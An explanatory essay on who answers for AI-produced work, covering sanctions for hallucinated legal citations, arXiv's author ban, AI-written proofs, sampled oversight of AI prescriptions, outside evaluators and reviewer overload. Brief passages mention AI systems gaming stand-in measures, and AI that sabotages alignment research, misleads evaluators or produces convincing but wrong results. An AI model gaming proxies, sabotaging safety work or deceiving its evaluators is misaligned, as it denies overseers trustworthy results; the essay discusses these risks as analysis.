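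Some lawyers who got caught filing false citations had arranged a check, but a poor one. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never looked up the citations himself. Of the 60 cases the brief cited, 14 didn't exist. He then made two more filings with false citations while the court was investigating the first. The judge entered judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

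In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven false or distorted quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

A signature can also give false assurance. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000. One had used ChatGPT to help write the briefs, and the other three had signed them without checking. A client might have taken the four signatures to mean that all four lawyers had read the citations.

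Courts tend to go easier on people who admit their mistakes. In *Dec v. Mullin*, an appeals court only admonished a lawyer who had apologised for citing two invented cases, partly because the cases supported a legal standard nobody disputed. It also criticised the opposing lawyers, though less severely, for not noticing the errors (Greenberg Traurig, *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear*, 2026).

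Leniency makes lawyers more likely to correct an error quickly, but it weakens their reason to check beforehand. If an apology halved the consultant's penalty to $5,000, checking would save only $270 even when 30% of errors are discovered. Courts can limit this problem by setting the ordinary penalty high enough to make checking worthwhile and increasing it when someone hides a mistake.

Judges have to answer for their own orders too. In October 2026, an appeals court ruled in a case where a Mississippi judge's law clerk had used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and misidentified the parties. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the court cancelled a later injunction and moved the case to another judge. Checking the draft could have caught the errors, but it couldn't have undone their effects.

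### Are sanctions working?

Robert gives Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The falling numbers may not reflect a real decline, because Charlotin learns of many cases late. If the quarters go by the date of each decision, the November figures imply that about 1,406 cases date from before April, but KIOS reported a total of just over 1,200 on 3 April. Charlotin must then have added roughly 200 of these older cases after that date, and more cases from recent quarters may still turn up.

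The decline may well be real, but sanctions may not have caused it. Charlotin mainly credits better AI. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis of 20 models in which the newest almost never cited nonexistent academic sources.

Citation errors haven't fallen steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft the same legal documents. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in the oldest version to 1.23% in one from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, so the rise doesn't contradict the newer analysis, but some people still use older models.

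The earlier increase in cases doesn't show that sanctions had failed, either. American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 while penalties were growing, but lawyers were also using AI more. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and how many of those contained errors. The database doesn't provide either figure because it covers only errors that a court discussed.

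Proposed rules may make lawyers' duty to check more explicit. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would have anyone who signs a filing declare that its citations and quotations aren't fabricated. Lawyers already had this duty, so the main benefit would probably be to remind them of it when they sign.

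Making citations easier to check might help more. Liu and colleagues tested a GPT-5-based agent that found 84.4% of the citation errors in a set of legal excerpts. Its combined accuracy score implies that nearly 60% of its objections were false alarms, so people would still have to look up many good citations. The agent also lacked some of the documents it needed, so Liu and colleagues call for better public access to legal data. That would particularly help people who represent themselves, who account for most of the American cases and often can't afford a commercial database.

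### Penalising authors who plainly didn't check

Scientists in many fields post their papers on arXiv, a public repository, before peer review. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in May 2026 that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked AI output. The ban is based on the principle that everyone who signs a paper as an author takes full responsibility for its contents (FlowingData, 2026).

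Evidence can include invented references or, in an example from 404 Media, a model's leftover instruction to the author to fill in a table with real experimental numbers. After the ban, arXiv may require authors to get their work through peer review elsewhere before accepting it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement usually ends after three such papers.

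An author who checks a proof carefully and still gets it wrong doesn't break this rule. The rule is fairer than punishing every error, and easier to enforce, because a moderator can find out that a reference doesn't exist without judging the science. But authors can avoid the penalty by checking only what moderators can easily see. An author could look up all 50 references in a paper and never test its statistical analysis.

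Enforcement has been weak in scientific publishing generally. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit that found invented references in 2,810 of 2.47 million biomedical papers. Publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the 2,810 by the time of the audit. If an author expects only a 1.6% chance of any consequence, the penalty in the consultant's example would have to be about $139,000 to justify the $400 check.

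Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 had an invented reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. These papers came out before the ban, so the figures don't measure its effect. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

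The rule could also penalize people who don't use AI. Sharp's *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* gives the example of an author who copies a reference from a trusted paper without opening the source. If an AI system invented that reference, the author and all co-authors could face a ban. Sharp still accepts the policy and concludes that scientists have to check more carefully. It seems reasonable to expect authors to look up their references, but a year's ban for one copied reference would be harsh.

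arXiv normally holds co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. This gives each of them a reason to check, but each may also assume that someone else has done it. For teams of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to identify and discipline whoever posted the paper, which makes sense because most members have no practical way to check it.

### Two reports and a book

Consulting firms have also had to answer for AI errors. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents that it had published the previous October. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* says the research group GPTZero could correctly match only five of the report's 45 citations to their sources. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it benefits from such findings. But UBS, Transport for London and other organisations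 named in the report also said its claims about them were untrue or misleading. KPMG could have learned this before publication by asking them.

KPMG responded that it expects all its people to follow its guidelines, including human oversight. But when everyone shares a duty, any one employee may have little reason to check 45 citations. Naming a person who must sign off on the sources would be more effective, if that person had time to check them.

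The Australian government had paid Deloitte for its report, which contained invented citations, and got part of its money back in 2025. People who had read KPMG's report over eight months had no similar contract with KPMG. Withdrawing a report warns future readers, but someone who has already copied a false claim into a presentation may never learn of the withdrawal.

In May 2026, five days after the publication of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, a *New York Times* reporter asked for the source of a quotation. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says 26 quotations did not hold up. They had stayed in the book through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and says it also altered some of the quotations.

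The editors challenged citations and caught broken links and missing sources, but they missed the quotations that read well. More rounds of the same kind of editing would probably have missed them too. Looking up all of the book's more than 400 citations, at ten minutes each, would take about 67 hours, which is a lot of work but not much compared with 15 months of editing.

Rosenbaum's responsibility for the book didn't prevent the errors, but it helped afterwards. The reporter knew whom to ask, and Rosenbaum accepted that he should have caught the errors. He has since prepared a corrected edition and confirmed one quotation with the journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said the words attributed to her in the original.

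### Who answers for an AI's proof?

A book has an author who can be embarrassed by its errors. When an AI system may have produced an entire mathematical proof, the company that released it, the people who prepared it and the system itself could each be considered its author.

OpenAI separates credit from responsibility. When it presented its ten mathematical results in August, it argued that listing human authors for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about, but it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that OpenAI signs such papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

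These positions differ mainly on credit. It may be more honest to list Claude as an author than a person who contributed nothing to the argument. But Claude can't lose a licence or repay a client, and a one-year ban wouldn't affect it. A paper that credits a model therefore also needs to name a person or company that will answer for its contents. Enomoto's paper does this differently. Its human author takes responsibility for statements an AI proved.

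A company can face some consequences that a model can't. If one of OpenAI's ten proofs failed, OpenAI would have to correct it and would lose some credibility. But a reader who gets stuck on a lemma needs someone who understands it, and a company's promise to take responsibility for the paper doesn't ensure that such a person exists. Mathematicians who insist on human authors therefore have a stronger case about responsibility than about credit.

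### From approving every case to sampling

In medicine, a doctor traditionally answers for each prescription. Utah is testing a different arrangement. Since October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how supervision loosens:

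| Patients | What the physician does | What this can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Stops a bad prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Finds a bad prescription, but perhaps after the patient has used it |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Finds frequent errors, but misses most isolated ones |

The early stages are good at revealing common errors. But if one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients will include no such case, and an 8% chance that the first 500 will include none. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the physician recognises each one.

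The value of the weekly sample depends on its size. Suppose Nolla's system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a week and a physician checks 50 at random. A single bad prescription has a 5% chance of being among them. If a fault in the system makes 5% of the prescriptions bad, the sample has at least a 92% chance of including one. Sampling can therefore help detect that a system has got worse, but it doesn't safeguard each patient. This may be acceptable for acne creams, whose effects are usually mild, but would be much harder to justify for a drug where one mistake could kill a patient.

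The companies that build the most powerful models have begun to let outside examiners in. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

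OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements give the public someone to ask other than the company, and an assessor with its own reputation to lose has a reason to look closely. Redactions are a limitation because readers can't judge evidence they haven't seen. In its October review of an Anthropic risk report, METR said that examples missing from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned this only because METR could tell them. An assessor who has to accept a redaction should at least be free to say whether it affects the conclusion.

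### Blame without the means to check

Holding someone responsible can also be unfair. In the 1980s David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, described a *responsibility–authority double bind*. A person has to answer for a decision that a machine effectively makes, but lacks the information or power to do more than accept or reject the result. People in this position may approve everything or refuse to use the machine.

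In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 shortly before the plane crashed. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them little practice at handling such an emergency by hand.

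The same could happen to an employee who has to sign 60 AI-written reports a day. If a proper check takes an hour, a larger penalty can't make 60 checks a day possible. It can only make the employee more anxious or push them to resign, while the firm can point to a human signature on every report.

This objection doesn't help most of the lawyers courts have fined, because they could have looked up their citations. The appeals court in *Dec v. Mullin* noted that legal databases make this easier than ever. The objection is stronger for people who represent themselves without access to those databases. It also applies to the client in the trademark case, who lost because of a lawyer's unchecked citations.

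One reply is to hold someone else responsible. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the 60 reports, that is the manager who set the quota, who can lower it or hire more reviewers. American legal ethics guidance already gives managers part of the duty. According to Vaquill, it requires lawyers who manage a firm to set clear policies on the use of AI.

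Employees should still answer for work they could have checked, but they need the time and the underlying data to check it, and the right to refuse to sign. If a firm penalises people for refusing, their signatures are poor evidence that anyone has checked the work.

Compensation also doesn't have to depend on blame. Employers can pay for harm caused by an error that no employee could reasonably have found, just as manufacturers often pay for defective products without anyone proving carelessness. A firm that knows it will have to pay may avoid using work it can't check, or it may buy insurance and add the premium to its price.

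In Utah's final stage, a physician who checks 50 of 1,000 prescriptions can reasonably answer for how carefully she read those 50. If one of the other 950 harms a patient, the company that built the system and the officials who approved the sampling should be responsible.

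## Where are the checks too slow or too narrow?

A weekly sample of acne prescriptions can reveal a fault in Nolla's system because the prescriptions are very similar. Research manuscripts differ far more, so a reader who learns that 50 of them are right still knows little about the 51st. Each manuscript therefore needs its own referee.

### When work arrives faster than referees can read it

Suppose 100 manuscripts arrive each month and referees can handle 60. The other 40 join a queue, so after a year 480 are waiting. If referees take them in order, a new manuscript waits 480/60 = 8 months before a referee opens it. After two years the wait is 16 months.

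| Manuscripts arriving each month | Referees can handle | Waiting after a year | Wait for a new manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 480 | 8 months |
| 100 | 80 | 240 | 3 months |
| 200 | 60 | 1,680 | 28 months |
| 100, of which 42 have formal proofs | 60 | 26 | About 2 weeks |

The last row assumes that a referee needs only a tenth of the usual time for a manuscript with a formal proof, because the referee only has to compare the formal statement with the claim. A month's refereeing work then equals that of about 62 ordinary manuscripts, and the queue almost disappears.

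About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October 2026 release had Lean formalisations. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a day later it withdrew three, leaving 719, because of a sign error in an argument that two of them had taken from the third. It also revised 14 others. These 17 changes don't give an error rate, since hardly anyone had read the rest.

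First Proof gives a rough idea of how much work the release created. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that its 30 referees spent two days on the June solutions. That is about a day and a half of one person's time for each of the 39 solutions. At that rate, 719 manuscripts would take one person about 1,100 working days, or a team of 30 seven to eight weeks.

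Some correct answers in First Proof took a mathematician hours to decipher, even though the problems were chosen for having short known proofs. Referees also can't easily replace one another when their fields differ. Infobae reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. An expert on fluids could do little to check the other six, even with a free month.

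The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, each of which may contain several proofs or consequences of one result, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. As the sign error showed, referees can save time by first checking the argument that the rest of a family depends on.

Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks on the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also asks OpenAI to list the problems its model failed to solve, out of the roughly 4,000 it was given. That list would help referees judge where the model is weak and which manuscripts to read first.

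Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. But AGMAI, the independent mathematics panel that had advised OpenAI, wanted companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). Publishing everything at once, with the unverified results in a separate list, would partly satisfy both.

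OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is convincing. This spares mathematicians from reading a proof that may fail, but only five people can check it for mistakes.

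Other work sometimes settles a question while a manuscript awaits review. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that one of the October manuscripts claims the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Less than seven weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis established a much stronger result. Readers who only want to know whether the claim is true no longer need a referee, though the manuscript's own argument could still be wrong.

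### Conferences with a deadline

A machine-learning conference has to announce its decisions on a fixed date, so it can't let papers wait for eight months. When there are too many papers, each one gets a less careful reading.

NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. The programme chairs' *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process* says that it had 20,518 reviewers. If each paper gets four reviews, each reviewer writes only about four on average. But many conferences now require authors to review, so the number of reviewers can grow with the number of papers even if there are no more experts with time to spare.

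Reviews also take less effort to produce now. In November 2025 *Nature* reported an analysis of about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another large conference. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written 21% of them entirely. The conference had enough reviews, but authors couldn't tell how many reviewers had read their papers closely.

You and colleagues call the mismatch *verification pressure*:

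Λ = R·C / B

R is the number of claims arriving in a given period, C is the effort needed for decisive evidence on one claim, and B is the effort reviewers have available. The ratio of effort needed to effort available is Λ = RC/B. If Λ is above 1, reviewers can verify only a share q = 1/Λ of the claims. In the example with 100 manuscripts and room for 60, Λ is about 1.67 and q is 60%. If submissions double, q falls to 30%.

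You et al. calculate C by dividing the hours a check takes by its decisiveness, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evidence settles the matter. A proof that takes 100 hours to read and has a decisiveness of 1 has a C of 100. A simulation that takes 10 hours to rerun but has a decisiveness of 0.05, because it leaves out much of the real world, has a C of 200.

Less checking also changes what authors do. In You and colleagues' model, an author spends a share e of their effort on sound work and the rest on polish, and receives

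f(e) + (1 − q)·γ·(1 − e)

The first term is the reward for sound work, which grows more slowly as e rises. The second is the reward for polish, which pays only when nobody verifies the paper. The number γ measures how well polish works, and AI writing tools may increase it. With f(e) = 2e − e², chosen here for illustration, an author does best by dividing their effort as follows:

| Share of papers verified (q) | Effectiveness of polish (γ) | Best share of effort on sound work |
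|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 80% |
| 30% | 1 | 65% |
| 30% | 2 | 30% |
| 30% | 3 | 0% |

A conference's reputation may not reflect a drop in checking, since it rests on papers from years when reviewers checked more of them. You et al. therefore want conferences to rebuild review around verification. AI tools would run code, compare it with the paper and produce evidence people can inspect. The aim is to increase B, the amount of checking a conference can do.

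They describe collapse as inevitable if B stays the same while claims and AI-made polish grow exponentially. But B will probably grow too, because the same AI systems that write papers can rerun experiments and formalise proofs. Whether it grows as fast as R has to be measured.

A conference can also choose which papers to verify, whereas the model assumes it picks them at random. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, so a conference with a similar acceptance rate and time to verify 30% could make a shortlist from a quick first reading, then verify every paper it is about to accept. Polish would still help a paper reach the shortlist, but not pass verification. However, some sound papers with poor presentation would never get a careful reading.

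A more serious objection is that the plan rewards claims that are easy to verify. Authors may turn to questions that a program can settle, even if others matter more. The paper by You and colleagues would itself be hard to assess this way. A program could confirm their algebra, but not their assumption that reviewers verify as many papers as their time allows. Some claims are also too expensive to check. A reviewer can't repeat a training run that cost a company $10 million.

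### Results that take years to appear

Some checks take decades, however many reviewers there are. Engineers can load a new bridge with lorries to confirm that it holds, but they learn little from this about how its steel will corrode over 50 years. The Morandi Bridge in Genoa opened in 1967 and collapsed in 2018, killing 43 people. A policy meant to raise children's earnings as adults also takes decades to show its effect, and nobody can score a forecast for 2046 until that year. By then, the AI system that made the forecast will be long obsolete, so a good result would be weak evidence about its successors.

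Judging the worth of a new idea can take just as long. One chapter of *Grant Sanderson*, Patel's interview with a well-known maker of mathematics videos, is about how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Bernhard Riemann, for example, presented his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Albert Einstein built his theory of gravity on it in 1915.

People who can't wait for the result they want use a *stand-in measure*, something they can observe early that usually goes along with that result. A government might use test scores after one term in place of adult earnings. Polish was a useful sign of effort until people could produce it without the effort, and a stand-in measure can fail in the same way if people can raise it without improving the result.

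Medicine has a well-documented case. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave many of them drugs that suppressed those beats. The drugs worked well by that measure. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, report what happened when researchers counted deaths:

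| | Patients | Deaths in about ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 (8.3%) |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 (3.5%) |

The researchers had admitted only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed in a preliminary test. Everyone in the first row had therefore passed the early check, yet they died more than twice as often as the patients on placebo. The extra beats were a sign of heart damage. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs themselves could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

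Nobody was trying to cheat in this case. An AI system trained to improve a stand-in measure will search much harder for ways to change it, including ways that do nothing for the real result. If an AI system optimises a plan for next term's test scores, those scores are therefore weaker evidence about adult earnings than the same scores from an ordinary school.

Stand-in measures are often the only evidence available, and some are good. They deserve more trust when similar changes in the past affected both the measure and the final result, and when whoever produced the work didn't know which measure people would use. Continuing to follow some cases to the end also helps people learn when the measure and the final result disagree.

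### What a proof checker leaves out

Lean can't establish who deserves credit for a proof. A citation in a Lean file is a comment, and the kernel that checks the proof doesn't process comments. A proof that takes its main idea from someone else's paper therefore passes whether or not it cites that paper.

This became a public dispute after OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two complaints. One concerns a result that improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University says the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own.

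The other result concerns groups, which are sets of objects that combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way, and OpenAI's model found a group that they can't. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge says the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI's announcement originally said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, but the company later changed that sentence.

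The two mathematicians disagree about what went wrong. Miller believes the lapses are deliberate and point to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best in the paper to credit earlier work, and blames the company's publicity. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. The change to the announcement supports the complaint that it understated the progress people had already made, but doesn't show that anyone hid a source on purpose, since a model can reproduce an argument from its training text without recording where it came from.

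The Leiden Declaration asks companies to follow the same standards as academic researchers, according to the University of Edinburgh. To credit earlier work, that means searching the literature before publishing. A search can find an earlier source but can't prove that none exists. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the October papers he looked at already cited others' work better.

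Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's editors, told Moskowitz about a colleague who used AI to generate 100 mathematical questions over a few months. Only one was really good, but Lean would have accepted correct answers to all of them.

### Is a solved problem only a proxy?

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. The declaration, which Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

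The medallists explain that the proxy used to work because solving a famous problem was a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until they could go into a textbook. An AI system can now supply the solution without anyone gaining the understanding, much as it can supply a tailored job proposal without the effort. The medallists fear that if statements pile up faster than people can absorb them, the ideas will never become part of what mathematicians know and teach.

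One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares this to flying someone to the summit of Everest, which is very different from climbing it (Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*). The same article doubts the medallists' fears, pointing out that calculators didn't end mathematics. The comparison with calculators is weak because they took over a routine part of the work, whereas AI now solves the problems that mathematicians build careers on.

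In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), who also has a Fields Medal, accepts that there is a crisis but disagrees with the letter about the purpose of mathematics. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who want to solve problems and need understanding to do it. He includes himself in the second group and doesn't want to tell them that they have the wrong attitude.

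He also describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but learned things about sequences that helped him years later. He tells the story to support the medallists' point that people learn from working on a problem. The story also suggests a limit to their worry. He spent his time on a case that Leonhard Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier, but he hadn't seen the answer, so he could still learn from working on it.

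A checked proof can also be a firm starting point for understanding. Someone who spends a year on an unchecked argument may find that it was wrong, and a formal proof of the same statement removes most of that risk. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that verified machine proofs add to mathematicians' tools, since mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully digested. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that human understanding can deepen even as producing results depends on it less.

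This reply shows that understanding is still possible, but somebody has to do the work. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes responsibility for correctness as the easier half, which machines can now take on. The other half, which is reading a proof, repairing it, teaching it and connecting it to other work, takes years. Rubinstein and others have started doing this for the Riemann hypothesis, but most of OpenAI's October results won't attract that much attention.

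Universities may make the shortage worse. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, points out that universities have long rewarded researchers for producing papers. A young mathematician who spends two years explaining an AI system's proof may have little to show a hiring committee. Doğan thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand a change in those rewards. Such a change would probably do more for understanding than asking AI companies to stop solving problems.

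### Work with no agreed check

Some work has no test that everyone accepts, not even a slow one. Conceptual research proposes definitions and arguments, such as an account of what it would mean for an AI system to be honest. A national AI strategy is as hard to check as a firm's five-year strategy. Much AI safety research also concerns systems that don't exist yet. TASTE showed that even experienced researchers sometimes disagree about which proposal is better.

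AI companies hope to hand more of this research to AI. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether people could trust the results of automated alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to behave as intended. He distinguishes experimental work, which people can judge much as they judge other science, from conceptual work, which they judge mostly by whether an argument seems right. He expects conceptual work to be harder to evaluate, but not hopelessly so.

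People can judge conceptual work directly or judge the process that produced it. A reader can find a contradiction in an argument without running an experiment, as philosophers have long done. To judge the process, researchers can test the same system on questions with known answers and look for signs that it is trying to mislead them. Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first, then using the findings about AI systems to evaluate the conceptual work.

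Many conceptual arguments also have parts that people can check. Suppose an argument depends on five independent steps, each 90% likely to be right. The probability that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If researchers can confirm four of them, the probability rises to 90%. But the step they can't check may well be the doubtful one. If that step is only 50% likely to be right, confirming the other four raises the probability for the whole argument from about 33% to at most 50%.

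John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is much more pessimistic. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he argues that people who don't understand a problem are badly placed to delegate it, because they may ask for the wrong thing and can't recognise a good answer. A town council that knows nothing about engineering can hire a bridge builder only because others have seen that builder's bridges stand. Nobody has a comparable record of controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

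In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth worries less about AI that deliberately sabotages safety research than about AI that produces "slop", results that look good to everyone involved but are wrong. Developers might then rely on those results when building a more powerful system.

How much wrong work accumulates depends on how often people later find the mistakes. Suppose researchers publish 100 conceptual claims a year and 30 are right. If readers accept 90% of the right claims and 60% of the wrong ones, 27 right and 42 wrong claims enter the field each year. After ten years:

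| Accepted wrong claims that people refute each year | Right claims in use | Wrong claims in use | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 136 | 34% |
| 5% | 270 | 337 | 56% |

Readers are equally easy to persuade in both rows, and only the rate of later refutation differs. Carlsmith's hope is more plausible in fields like the one in the first row, where experiments keep producing surprises that force people to reconsider. Wentworth's fear fits fields like the one in the second row, where an argument can stand for years because nothing tests it.

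AI could raise the refutation rate, since it can search for counterexamples to old claims as readily as it can write new claims. It could also lower the rate, because ten times as many claims would leave people less time to revisit each one.

A mistaken definition in philosophy can go uncorrected for 20 years without doing much harm, but the refutation of a safety argument may come too late to help if developers have already released the system it was about.
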